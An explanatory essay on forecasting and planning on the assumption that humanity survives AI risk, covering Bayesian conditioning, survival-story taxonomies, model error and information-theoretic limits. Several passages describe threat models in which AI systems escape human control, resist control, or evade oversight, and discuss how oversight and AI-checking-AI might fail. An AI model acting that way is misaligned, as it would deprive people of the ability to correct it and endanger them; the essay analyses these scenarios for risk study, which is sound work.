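# Forecasting and deciding on the assumption of an unlikely survival

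## The question and the ideas it needs

Some forecasts and plans matter only if humanity survives. A pension fund, for example, invests for people who will draw their money in forty years, which matters only if people are alive then. Here, "survival" means that humanity avoids extinction, or a comparably complete and permanent loss of its future, over the period in question. Most forecasters assume survival without saying so. This assumption becomes a problem when a forecaster thinks survival is unlikely.

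Suppose an economist thinks there is a 1% chance that humanity will survive to 2060, because she expects companies to build AI systems that escape human control. A client asks her what the economy will be like in 2060 if people are still around. Her ordinary forecast doesn't answer him, because it describes the course of events she thinks most likely, in which AI development continues and output grows very fast. She thinks that course almost always ends in extinction, and the client is asking only about the 1% of cases in which people survive.

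To answer him she has to condition on survival, which means working out how likely everything else is on the assumption that survival happens. For any feature X of the future, the rule is

P(X given survival) = P(X and survival) / P(survival).

To see how the rule works, imagine a thousand equally likely courses of events. In 960 of them, AI development continues to 2060. In the other 40 something halts it, perhaps attacks on data centres or a collapse of civilisation that destroys most technical knowledge. The economist thinks that people survive in 2 of the 960 and in 8 of the 40. That makes ten survival worlds (courses of events in which people survive), which is her 1%. Eight of those ten contain a halt, so assuming survival raises her probability of a halt from 4% (her prior) to 80% (her posterior). She has learned nothing new about AI. She has only set aside the 990 worlds that the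 client did not ask about. But if she expects a boom wherever development continues and a shrunken economy wherever it halts, her probability of a boom falls from 96% to 20%, and her forecast changes from a boom to a shrunken economy.

The numbers are invented, and other numbers would change the forecast less. But this example shows why asking what will probably happen can be quite different from asking what will probably happen if we survive.

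### Trends and breaks

Much practical forecasting relies on trend extrapolation, which means continuing a pattern measured in past data. Suppose a household's electricity use has grown by about 2% a year for ten years and reached 3,000 kilowatt-hours last year. A sensible guess for this year is 3,060 kilowatt-hours. Making this guess doesn't require knowing why use has grown, but it does require that the same causes continue to operate.

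Now the household buys an electric car and charges it at home, which adds 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The old rule's forecasts are then about 2,000 kilowatt-hours too low every year. This is a structural break, a lasting change in the process that generates the data, after which a model fitted to earlier data errs systematically. A very cold winter would also make the forecast wrong, but it is not a structural break because use would drop back towards the old line the following year.

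Breaks can be far larger than that. Yubari, a coal-mining city on the Japanese island of Hokkaido, had roughly 110,000 people in 1960. Martin Sustrik reports in an essay on LessWrong, an online forum focused on reasoning and AI risk, that fewer than 7,000 remain and that the pupils of seven elementary schools and four junior high schools now fit into two buildings. A planner who had sized the classrooms from the records of the mining years would have overestimated the space needed by more each decade, however carefully the city had kept those records.

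The economist with the 1% estimate has this kind of problem. Her data on growth, wages and investment come from years in which AI development continued. In eight of her ten survival worlds it stopped, and whatever stopped it may have disrupted the economic trends too. In the other two, the trends may still hold. She cannot tell how much to trust her data until she has some idea of why people survived.

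### Where the question came from

The question grew out of a dispute about how best to improve the long-run future. People who care about the far future have mostly tried to prevent extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. In August 2025, the research organisation Forethought published *Better Futures*, a series of essays whose lead author is the philosopher William MacAskill. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) adds a second aim, to improve the future that people get if they avoid such catastrophes. He calls the two aims Surviving and Flourishing.

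A supplement to the series, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), puts the distinction into a formula. The value of the future runs on a scale from 0, for the total extinction of life that began on Earth, to 1, for the best future that people could feasibly reach. Let S be the probability of survival this century, and let F, flourishing, be how good the future is expected to be, given survival. The expected value of the future is then an average over two cases:

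expected value = S × F + (1 − S) × (expected value without survival).

Forethought count as non-survival any outcome that practically guarantees a future within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. The second term therefore almost vanishes, and what remains is the two-factor model:

expected value ≈ S × F.

The derivation also treats the chance of lasting through later centuries as a constant that present actions cannot change, and drops it. The threshold is "near zero" instead of "zero" because, on many moral views, a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals would leave a future of some small value. If the threshold were zero, such a takeover would count as survival, which is not what the word usually means. Some cases near the threshold are still hard to classify. A future in which a few humans live on indefinitely, with no power and a tiny share of the available resources, might or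 might not count as survival, depending on how one values such lives.

MacAskill puts the chance of survival above 80% and flourishing below 10%. At exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would increase this to 0.1, as much as eliminating the risk of not surviving would. This comparison is the core of his case for putting more effort into flourishing.

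The formula also requires a forecast, because F is an expectation taken over survival worlds alone. Work on flourishing can only help in those worlds, so judging it requires knowing what they are like. Forethought mentions the governance of space as a promising area, since early decisions about rights to mine asteroids may set precedents for much larger resources later. Suppose good mining rules would raise the value of the future by five points on a hundred-point scale wherever AI development continues and a space industry grows up, but would do nothing where development halts. Averaged over all thousand of the economist's worlds, the rules seem to add 4.8 points, but they add only 1 point when averaged over her ten survival worlds. The first figure is nearly five times too high because it includes benefits in worlds where nobody is left to enjoy them.

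A reply to MacAskill on LessWrong took up this difficulty. It grants that the multiplication could still favour flourishing at a 1% chance of survival, if some action raised flourishing a hundredfold. Its objection concerns whether anyone could identify such an action, and it rests on three claims:

- Survival worlds are harder to reason about when survival is unlikely, because the assumptions, models and trends that serve for ordinary futures may fail in them.
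- Survival worlds are then also more diverse, so that an action which does good in one may do harm in another.
- The events that bring survival about may wash out earlier efforts, leaving little or nothing of their effects.

The reply illustrates the first claim with brain uploads, which are human minds that run as software copied from scanned brains. If uploads arrived by 2030, a forecaster should put less trust in economic trends measured before them. In all existing data on wages and growth, a new skilled worker takes about twenty years to raise and train. Uploads could be copied in the time it takes to copy a file, so any trend that depended on the scarcity of skilled people would no longer hold. This would be a structural break like the household's electric car, but it would affect most of the economy at once.

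The example shows that a survival world with uploads would be hard to forecast, but not that most survival worlds contain anything of the kind. Even according to the reply, a forecaster could think survival very unlikely and still expect an ordinary world if it came, for instance if survival depended on one lucky accident in the training of one AI system. The claim about diversity also depends on how the routes to survival relate to one another, where a route is a class of survival worlds in which survival happened for the same reason. On washing out, MacAskill argues in one of his essays that the effects of some near-term events will persist, but a general defence of persistence does not settle what happens after an upheaval large enough to have saved everyone.

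### Who else needs such forecasts

The problem also arises for people who don't accept MacAskill's way of valuing the future, including ordinary savers. In *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, an investor who expects AI development to end badly explains why he and his spouse sold their shares in AI companies. Money saved for 2040 is useful to them only if they are alive then. He reasons that if they are, their OpenAI holdings will probably have become worthless one way or another, so it made sense to sell them in 2025. He also had doubts about the company, but gives survival as the main reason.

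He may be wrong to infer that the shares will be worthless if he survives. If AI turned out to be much easier to control than he fears, he would survive and the shares might be worth a fortune. Selling makes sense only if he thinks this is much less likely than surviving with the industry halted or ruined. Still, he is right to ask what his investments would be worth if he survives, because a high expected return on AI shares may come entirely from outcomes in which he does not.

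He compares this kind of planning to carrying an umbrella, which keeps a walker dry without changing the chance of rain. Planning for survival worlds likewise does not change the chance of survival, and he does not offer it as a substitute for trying to raise that chance. How much to save still depends on the chance of survival, because the less likely the future is, the weaker the case for saving money instead of spending it now. The choice of which assets to hold depends on what survival worlds are like.

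Pension planners also face both questions and can easily confuse them. According to the discussion under *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism about AI, offers its staff no retirement plan. A participant was asked whether this was because staff expected to die or because they thought survivors of an AI transition would not need a pension. He thought the reason had originally been the belief about survivors but had become the expectation of death. Both reasons justify the same policy, but they would fail in different ways. The belief about survivors is a forecast that assumes survival, and it would be badly wrong if AI development stopped early and people still grew old and needed an income.

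People who write long-lived laws are in a similar position. A treaty on asteroid mining, or a statute on the legal standing of AI systems, may be meant to last for generations. If its drafters think survival is unlikely, the institutions they expect to enforce it may be what has to change for anyone to be there to obey it.

### How much depends on the estimate of survival

Informed people differ enormously over how likely survival is. Forethought considers any estimate from 65% to 99% reasonable for this century. MacAskill's own estimate is above 80%, and he thinks this view is widely held. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at the other extreme. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), they argue that creating superintelligent AI in the near future would almost certainly cause human extinction, according to a review notice in MyPodcastData's *Explore every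 episode of the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular)*.

That claim is about what follows if someone builds such a system soon, and it doesn't mean that the overall chance of survival is low. In the discussion under *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, the participant who spoke about pensions put the chance of doom at roughly 99% if Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, began within a year to have its AI systems repeatedly improve themselves. He gave that condition only a 10–20% chance. He found the odds harder to state if the cycle did not start by then, partly because something would have to have prevented it, and he could not say how that would affect later development. This is the economist's problem too, since once the expected course of events is ruled out, the forecast depends on what happened instead.

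The rule for conditioning limits how much assuming survival can change an optimist's forecast. Since "X and survival" can never be more probable than X alone, assuming survival can multiply the probability of X by at most 1 / P(survival). For someone who puts survival at 80%, the limit is 1.25. A halt in AI development with a prior of 4% can then rise to 5% at most, and continued development can fall no lower than 95%. Such a forecaster can assume survival and keep nearly the same picture of the future. If the probability of survival were 65%, the halt could reach about 6%.

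For the economist who puts survival at 1%, the limit is 100, which in practice is no limit. Assuming survival could raise her probability of a halt from 4% to certainty, leave it at 4%, or lower it if she thinks people survive mostly by some route that leaves AI development running. Her 1% estimate doesn't determine which, because that depends on why people survive in the ten worlds where they do.

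## Listing the ways to survive and working out how likely each becomes

The economist's ten survival worlds were easy to sort because the example gave the counts. A real forecaster has to supply the numbers herself. She lists the courses that events might take, so that they don't overlap and together cover every possibility. She gives each course a prior and estimates the chance that people survive if events go that way. She multiplies these two numbers for each course, then adds the products to get the total chance of survival. To condition on survival, she divides each product by that total, which gives the course's posterior, its share of the survival worlds.

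Here is such a list from a forecaster slightly less gloomy than the economist. The numbers are invented.

| Course of events | Prior | Chance of survival | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present trends continue | 90% | 0.5% | 0.45% | 6% |
| AI progress stalls | 5% | 60% | 3% | 42% |
| Someone enforces a halt | 2% | 50% | 1% | 14% |
| She has overestimated the danger | 3% | 90% | 2.7% | 38% |
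| Total | 100% | | 7.15% | 100% |

Here, "present trends continue" means that AI development continues and is about as dangerous as the forecaster believes. Without the condition about danger, the top row would overlap with the bottom row, where development also continues.

If she assumes survival, the probability of the course she expected falls from 90% to 6%, and courses she thought unlikely make up the other 94%. AI development still continues in the top and bottom rows, which together make up about 44% of her survival worlds.

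Now suppose she thought AI much safer and put survival under continuing trends at 90%, leaving her priors and every other number the same. The product for continuing trends becomes 81%, the total becomes 87.7%, and continuing trends account for 92% of the survival worlds.

The posteriors depend only on the ratios between the products. If she halved every chance of survival, the total would fall to about 3.6% but the last column would not change. A forecaster can therefore be very unsure how likely survival is and still be confident about what the survival worlds look like, as long as her doubts change every row by the same factor.

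The weak point of the table is the 0.5%. If she had written 5% instead, total survival would have risen only from 7.15% to 11.2%, but the share of survival that comes from continuing trends would have risen from 6% to 40%. Few people can tell a 0.5% chance from a 5% chance on a question like this. Someone who wants to know what survival worlds are like should spend much of her effort on that number, even though it hardly affects her overall estimate of survival.

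She may also have left a possibility off her list. Suppose she moves one percentage point from continuing trends to a new row, "something not on this list", and gives that row an even chance of survival. The new row would account for between 6% and 7% of her survival worlds, slightly more than continuing trends, which has a prior of 89%. When survival is unlikely, a row for unlisted possibilities can matter as much as the outcome the forecaster thinks most likely.

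### Four survival stories

The invented list has four rows because four are easy to follow. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, derives its list from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive only if one of these premises is false, and the paper describes two ways each could be false.

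- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: extremely powerful systems exist and some have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

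The authors count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as destruction. They don't include a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people free in their private lives. They ask about the next few thousand years. They raise objections to every survival story.

One argument against a technical plateau is that AI systems able to do AI research could speed up their own improvement. Another is that performance has improved predictably as developers spent more on computing power. Even a plateau near human level might not remove the danger, since millions of such systems in charge of the economy and the weapons might be enough. Defenders of a plateau reply that language models may never learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human text to train them on. Critics answer that such obstacles bear more on the next few decades than on millennia.

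A cultural plateau requires governments to agree that AI threatens everyone, to give up large benefits, and to trust their rivals to do the same. Any country or company that drops out of the race still faces the risk that the others create. The paper suggests that the most likely way past these obstacles may be an accident. The larger the accident, the more likely it is to bring about a ban, but the less likely it is to happen. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, yet cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them. No ban that followed an accident has yet held back a technology for a thousand years.

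Alignment in this sense requires only that AI systems have no reason to destroy people, even if they don't care about them. The authors still doubt it will happen, because companies will train AI workers to advance one firm's interests against another's, which brings the systems into conflict with some people from the start. Systems with quite different aims may still compete with humans for resources and resist human attempts to control them. Even a harmless system might not end the danger. If it flew off into space, for example, the companies would build another that was more useful to them.

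Oversight has to work almost perfectly for a very long time. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch. Developers might use AI to improve the safeguards, but the authors expect the balance between danger and safety to fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough for catastrophe. They also expect developers to treat any period of safety as an opportunity to build more powerful AI.

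Much of this case depends on the length of the period considered. If good oversight leaves a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster each year, the chance of disaster is about 95% over three thousand years but only about 3% between now and 2060. Similarly, a ban that lasts forty years would fail on the philosophers' timescale but would last long enough for someone planning a pension. The objections to oversight and to bans are therefore much weaker for the economist's client than for the philosophers.

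### From the stories to the survival worlds

To estimate the chance of doom, Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as four layers of protection. They ask how likely a technical plateau is, then how likely a ban is if there is no plateau, then how likely alignment is if both have failed, and so on. Doom requires every layer to fail, so its probability is the product of the four chances of failure. If each layer has an even chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

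The paper works this out for five imaginary forecasters. The same inputs also determine how each forecaster's survival worlds divide among the stories, which the paper leaves out. The table gives the paper's figures for doom, followed by these shares. The numbers in brackets are the chances each forecaster gives to the four layers, in order.

| Forecaster | Doom | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight |
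|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist (90% each) | 0.01% | 90% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| Moderate optimist (50% each) | 6.25% | 53% | 27% | 13% | 7% |
| Alignment fan (10, 20, 50, 40%) | 21.6% | 13% | 23% | 46% | 18% |
| Cultural plateau fan (5, 30, 20, 10%) | 47.9% | 10% | 55% | 26% | 10% |
| Pessimist (10% each) | 65.6% | 29% | 26% | 24% | 21% |

Nearly all of the strong optimist's survival worlds are of one kind, while the pessimist's are spread almost evenly over four. The order of the layers explains part of this difference. The strong optimist thinks alignment would work nine times in ten if needed, but an earlier layer has nearly always saved people already, so alignment saves them in fewer than one survival world in a hundred. Pessimism alone doesn't determine how widely the worlds are spread. The alignment fan is more pessimistic than the moderate optimist, yet nearly half of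 her survival worlds come from one story.

The authors conclude that modest disagreements about single stories compound into enormous ones about doom. By their figures, the pessimist rates destruction 6,561 times as likely as the strong optimist does. They mistakenly describe this as the gap in the chance of survival, which is 99.99% for the optimist and 34% for the pessimist, a factor of about three. They also conclude that the chance of doom is at least 5% or so. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must still give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance, if the plateaus fail, to keep doom to 5%. An optimist therefore has to be quite confident of particular stories, and the authors think their objections rule out that much confidence.

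By the same arithmetic, extreme pessimists have a lot to justify. None of the five is close to the economist's 1%. To reach 1% with four equal layers, a forecaster would have to give each layer only about one chance in four hundred of working, even assuming the earlier ones had failed. The objections make each story look difficult, but they hardly justify odds that long against each one.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a related case in 2023. He gave humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover, even if the groups who worry about misaligned AI gained almost no more people or influence and nobody made a surprising discovery about safety. He called this outcome "success without dignity" and described how it might happen.

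In his account, the companies first build systems of roughly human ability. The most capable models of 2023 learned mainly by predicting text written by people, followed by a little training by reward. Such a model might learn a concept like "do what my supervisor is hoping for", and a little more training might be enough to make it act on that concept. Fairly ordinary precautions could help, such as using AI systems to check other AI systems for signs of danger. If this worked and was cheap, safe systems would soon far outnumber unsafe ones. They could then do safety research, gather evidence that persuades governments to act, or repair security holes faster than attackers find them.

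Karnofsky conceded that AI systems might surpass human ability too quickly for this, that systems with human-level ability might already have ambitious goals of their own, and that a few hostile systems might do fatal damage no matter how many friendly ones there were. He thought each of these less than 50% likely. He also expected rewards to make up a larger share of training later, which would weaken his account of how a model acquires its aims.

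Karnofsky adds a scenario in which people survive without a rescue, even though companies and governments behave about as well as they usually do and many precautions are poor. He compares this to a mosquito net with gaping holes, whose owner may still not catch malaria. The scenario doesn't require the world to depart from its trends, at least until human-level systems arrive. He expects enormous change after that, so his survival worlds get past the danger in ordinary ways but may later become very unfamiliar.

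### When the argument for doom is wrong

A doctor tells a patient that her disease kills 99 people in 100 within ten years. Ten years later she is well. She may be the one in a hundred who survives the disease, or the doctor may have misread her scan. If one in fifty such diagnoses comes from misreading a healthy patient's scan, a misreading is about twice as likely as luck to explain her survival.

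Forecasts of doom can go wrong in the same way. A low probability of survival usually comes from an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what this possibility does to estimates of catastrophe. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument about it is sound. An analyst who calculates the risk really provides the probability of X given A. The probability of X itself is

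P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so if the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument was flawed.

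Ord and colleagues were concerned with reassuring calculations, such as those that physicists made for particle colliders. But they note that the situation is symmetric, and that doubt about an argument for a very high probability brings the probability down. An argument for near-certain doom is of this kind. Suppose that survival has a 1% chance if the argument is sound, that the argument has a 10% chance of being unsound, and that survival has a 70% chance if it is. Then

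P(survival) = 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.079.

Survival is almost eight times as likely as the argument alone implied. Cases in which the argument is unsound contribute 0.07 of the 0.079, so given survival, there is an 89% chance that the argument was unsound. Doubt about an argument matters far less when its conclusion is moderate. If the argument, when sound, implied a 40% chance of survival and the other numbers stayed the same, the 89% would fall to 16%.

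In that 89%, AI development may have gone on much as everyone expected, with the forecaster mistaken about how dangerous it was. Nobody needs to have bombed a data centre, and civilisation need not have collapsed. Many survival worlds may therefore be ordinary, even for someone whose argument makes survival look extremely unlikely. The bottom row of the route table covers this possibility, which had a prior of 3% but made up 38% of the survival worlds.

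To estimate the chance of a mistake, Ord and colleagues look for evidence in science and medicine. They cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, but these were mostly rounding or copying mistakes, so that figure overstates how often the conclusions were wrong.

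"Probing the Improbable" divides an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, each of which can fail separately. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, but his theory was wrong because it left out radioactivity, which heats the planet from within and was unknown in his day. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but they left one kind of lithium out of their model of the explosion, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected.

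Arguments for doom from AI involve little calculation, so if they are wrong, the error is most likely in the theory or the model. The theory might be that any sufficiently capable agent seeks power, and the model that present training methods produce such agents. Someone who is 95% sure of the theory, and 95% sure of the model if the theory holds, leaves about a 10% chance that at least one of them is wrong. That seems a modest allowance for error in claims about machines that nobody has yet built.

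The 70% is harder to defend. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, because the disaster might happen for some other reason. The figure should be the chance of survival the forecaster would give if she had never seen the argument, adjusted for whatever else she knows. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that surprises seldom help would put it much lower. If it were 20%, overall survival would be 2.9% and the argument would be unsound in 69% of survival worlds. If it were 5%, that share would fall to 36%.

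A second argument for doom would also reduce the effect if it were independent of the first. If each had a 10% chance of being unsound, both would fail only 1% of the time. If the chance of survival is 1% when at least one argument is sound and 70% when neither is, the overall chance of survival is 1.7%, and both arguments have failed in about 41% of the worlds where we survive. But arguments about AI are seldom independent. Two that both assume AI systems will pursue long-term goals would fail together if that assumption were false.

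### An estimate that already allows for mistakes

If the economist reached her 1% by assuming that an argument was right, she should adjust it for the chance that the argument is wrong. If the 1% already allows for that chance, it is her final estimate, and adjusting it again would count the same doubt twice.

Ord and colleagues explain why an argument alone can't deliver such a final figure. An argument can allow for errors in some of its parts, for instance by proving the same point in two ways, but it can't fully allow for a flaw in itself, because that would take a further argument about it. The economist can judge how likely her own reasoning is to be flawed, though she may judge badly.

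She can check whether her 1% includes model error. If it does, the chance that her argument is unsound, multiplied by the chance of survival in that case, can't exceed 1%. Suppose she agrees that survival would have a 70% chance if the argument failed. Then the argument can have at most a one in seventy chance of failing, so she must be more than 98.5% sure that it is sound. If she is less sure than that, her 1% doesn't fully account for model error.

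Even when a very low estimate properly allows for mistakes and so passes the check, the survival worlds can still be mostly ordinary. Suppose her argument gives survival a 0.3% chance and has a 1% chance of being unsound, in which case survival is again 70% likely. The total is 1% and needs no further correction, yet her argument is unsound in about 70% of her survival worlds.

It also matters whether people survived by luck or because the model was wrong. A lucky outcome is one the model allows but makes improbable, like the patient who really had the disease and recovered. The 0.5% chance under continuing trends in the route table is this kind of luck, because the danger was as great as the forecaster thought and people escaped it. A violation of the model means something in it was false, like the misread scan.

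These two ways of surviving call for different forecasts. If people were alive in 2060 through luck, the danger could still be there in 2061, and they would have to survive it again for any longer plan to work. If they were alive because powerful AI systems are easier to control than the forecaster believed, later systems of the same kind would probably be safer too. Anyone estimating flourishing for MacAskill's two-factor model needs to know which kind of survival is more likely.

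### Explanations that come back

The physicist E. T. Jaynes studied how an improbable result can make an explanation that everyone had dismissed plausible again. In *Multiple hypothesis testing*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), an inspector wants to know whether she has a good batch of widgets or a bad one, in which one widget in three is defective. She tests fifty and all fifty are defective. If those are the only two possibilities, she almost certainly has the bad batch. Yet nobody would believe that, because a batch with one defective widget in three would almost never yield fifty defective ones in a row.

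A sensible person would look for a third possibility, such as a broken machine that makes nearly every widget defective. Suppose the inspector gave this a one-in-a-million chance beforehand. She could safely ignore it while the results were normal, and Jaynes compares such a hypothesis to a fire extinguisher, which does nothing until it is needed. After fifty defective widgets it is by far the best explanation, because it makes that result likely and the other two make it all but impossible.

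Like the fifty widgets, the assumption of survival can revive explanations that seemed too unlikely to consider. A forecaster who is nearly sure of doom has set these explanations aside, and she has to reconsider them when she assumes survival. Several may become plausible at once, and she then has to ask which explains survival best.

In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, another section of the book, Jaynes discusses an experiment that two researchers reported in 1954. Gloria Stewart guessed cards, with a one in five chance of being right each time. Chance alone should have given her about 7,420 correct guesses out of 37,100, give or take 77. The researchers reported 9,410. If chance and telepathy were the only possible explanations, anyone would have to be practically certain of telepathy unless they started with a minute prior for it.

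Jaynes adds the possibilities that someone made mistakes in the records, that Mrs Stewart used a small mirror, and that the researchers left out her bad days or invented the results. Any of these could produce the reported score about as easily as telepathy could, and Jaynes thinks each was more likely to begin with. So the remarkable score makes him believe in error or deception, and an even more remarkable one would strengthen that belief.

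Applied to survival, this means we should weigh the revived explanations by their priors as well as by how well they explain the result. Secret sabotage by aliens would explain survival perfectly, but so might a false premise in the argument for doom, which most people would have thought far more likely. According to the LessWrong reply to MacAskill, survival worlds that differ widely from the expected one are likely to outnumber those that differ in a single respect. Jaynes's reasoning gives some cause to doubt this, because arguments are often mistaken and a mistake needs no extraordinary event.

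The dull explanation isn't always right, though. Jaynes recalls that educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as ignorant folklore. They changed their minds after meteorites fell at L'Aigle in 1803 and left fragments for French scientists to study. A forecaster therefore has to compare the prior probability that she made a mistake with those of a stall, a ban and whatever else is on her list, rather than simply assume that survival means she was mistaken.

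### How survival links its causes

So far each course of events has had its own row. But several things that favour survival can happen in the same world, and assuming survival changes how they are correlated.

Cappelen and colleagues imagine a castaway on a desert island whom either of two boat companies may rescue. If each company independently has a 10% chance of sending a boat, there is a 19% chance that at least one boat comes and he survives. Given that he survived, the chance that company 1 sent a boat is 10/19, or 53%. If he then learns that company 2 sent one, the chance for company 1 drops back to 10%, because company 2's boat already accounts for his survival. If he learns that company 2 didn't, company 1 must have. So although the companies decide independently, among the cases where he survives, a boat from one makes a boat from the other less likely.

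Two independent causes of the same outcome become negatively correlated once someone assumes the outcome happened. This is Berkson's paradox, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital patients in 1946.

It warns against imagining survival worlds in which everything went well at once. If each of the pessimist's four layers has an independent 10% chance of working, exactly one works in 85% of survival worlds. Evidence that governments had banned dangerous research would then be a reason to expect less from alignment in the same world, because the ban already explains survival. If each layer has the moderate optimist's 50% chance, exactly one works in only 27% of survival worlds, and more than one works in the rest. The effect is therefore strongest for people who think survival is unlikely.

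The negative link between causes also depends on each cause being enough by itself. If survival needed both a ban and good oversight, every world where we survive would have both. The causes may also have been positively linked before we assumed survival, since competent governments would make both bans and good oversight more likely, and that link could outweigh the negative one.

Assuming survival can shift even beliefs that seem unrelated to it. The reply to MacAskill gives an example in which the probability that animals have as much moral weight as humans falls from 59% to 34%. If humans are special in some way, animals probably matter less, and machines as clever as people are harder to build. Survival is much more likely if nobody can build such machines, so assuming survival makes it more likely that humans are special and less likely that animals matter as much.

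One set of invented numbers that produces these figures starts with a 30% chance that humans are special. If humans are special, there is a 10% chance that animals have equal weight and a 50% chance that people can build machines as clever as themselves. If humans aren't special, those chances are 80% and 90%. The chance of survival is 1% if people can build such machines and 90% if they can't. The prior probability that animals have equal weight is then 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 59%. Assuming survival raises the chance that humans are special from 30% to 66% and lowers the chance that animals have equal weight to 34%.

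The shift depends entirely on the link. Someone who thinks that an animal's moral weight depends on its capacity to suffer, and that this has no bearing on what engineers can build, should keep her 59%. Someone who accepts the link has still learned nothing about animals, so she should also use 59% to decide how to treat the animals on a farm today. She should use 34% for decisions that matter only if people survive, such as how to write animal protection into a constitution for the distant future.

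## How much of the expected world is left once survival is assumed

Training an AI model starts from random numbers, called its initialisation. Suppose that a single training run decides whether humanity survives, and that 1% of the possible initialisations lead to a harmless system. People would then survive only by luck, but until that run, most worlds in which they survive would look as a forecaster expected. Wages, elections and energy prices would have gone as she predicted, because they are unrelated to which initialisation the run happens to use.

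This example, from the LessWrong reply to MacAskill, is a local departure, meaning a survival world that differs from the expected one in a single respect. A wide departure differs in many respects, such as a world where civilisation has collapsed or, in the reply's example, where aliens have sabotaged the AI system. The reply accepts that local departures are possible but expects, without argument, that wide ones dominate on most people's views. We can test part of this claim with probability theory, which limits how much an assumption can change a forecast.

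### Measuring the change

Relative entropy measures how far a new set of probabilities has moved from an old one. For each possible world, divide its new probability by its old one and take the logarithm to base 2. Then average the results, weighting each world by its new probability. If P is the old distribution and Q the new one,

D(Q, P) = sum over worlds w of Q(w) × log2(Q(w) / P(w)).

Bits measure how far beliefs shift. Learning how a fair coin landed shifts them by one bit, because the probability of that result doubles from a half to one.

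When the new information is that people survive, conditioning removes every world without survival and divides the probability of each remaining world by p, the chance of survival. The ratio is therefore 1/p for every remaining world, and the average of the logarithms is exactly log2(1/p). Each of the economist's ten survival worlds, for instance, goes from one chance in a thousand to one in ten, a hundredfold increase, and log2(100) is about 6.6 bits. For someone who puts survival at 80%, the change is only about 0.3 bits. Mathematicians use this identity routinely, and *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (2026) relies on it in a proof about two-player games.

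At a 1% chance of survival, the total is 6.6 bits whether people survive through a lucky initialisation or a collapse of civilisation. The two cases differ in how those bits are divided among the features of the world. With a lucky initialisation, they all go to one feature.

The total also limits how many independent fifty-fifty questions the assumption of survival can settle. Each takes one bit, so assuming a survival that had a 1% chance can settle at most six. If people survived only when ten independent coin tosses all came up heads, the chance of survival would be about 0.1%, not 1%.

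### A hundred independent trends

Suppose the forecaster follows 100 trends that are independent under her prior. Assuming survival shifts her forecast for each trend by some number of bits. Holenstein proves in *Parallel Repetition* that, for independent quantities, these shifts add up to at most log2(1/p), where p is her prior probability of survival. His proof, which follows one by Ran Raz, shows that the sum of the shifts is no larger than the shift in the joint distribution, which is itself at most log2(1/p).

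Pinsker's inequality converts a shift in bits into a limit on changes in probability. Let d be the largest change in the probability of any event that concerns one trend, such as wages doubling by 2060. For a shift of b bits, d² is at most about 0.35 × b. At a 1% chance of survival, the squares of the hundred changes therefore add up to at most 2.3. Their average is at most 0.023, so the average change is at most the square root of that, or about 15 percentage points. Holenstein uses a looser version of the inequality, which would give 26 points.

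Holenstein was studying games in which two players answer questions without communicating. The calculation for survival is original but uses these standard results, and the table extends it to other estimates.

| Chance of survival | Total shift | Limit on the average change, 100 independent trends |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.3 bits | 3 points |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 11 points |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 15 points |
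| 0.1% | 10 bits | 19 points |

The limit grows slowly as survival becomes less likely, and real cases can come close to it. If each of the hundred trends has an even chance of going well, and people survive only if at least 62 of them do, the chance of survival is just over 1%. Assuming survival then raises the chance that any particular trend goes well by 13 points, from 50% to 63%.

Because 15 points is an average, one trend could move by 99 points while the others stayed where they were, as with the lucky initialisation. But no more than nine trends could move by 50 points or more, even if she followed a thousand.

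The limit also applies only to individual trends, not to the links between them. Suppose people survive only if two independent fifty-fifty questions, such as whether energy is cheap and whether trade is free, have the same answer. Assuming survival leaves each at 50%, but learning one answer now reveals the other. A forecaster who checked only individual trends would see no change, and her forecasts of how they combine would be wrong.

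### When trends share a cause

These numbers are reassuring because they apply to independent trends, but real trends are seldom independent. Wages, investment, electricity demand and share prices may all depend on whether AI development continues.

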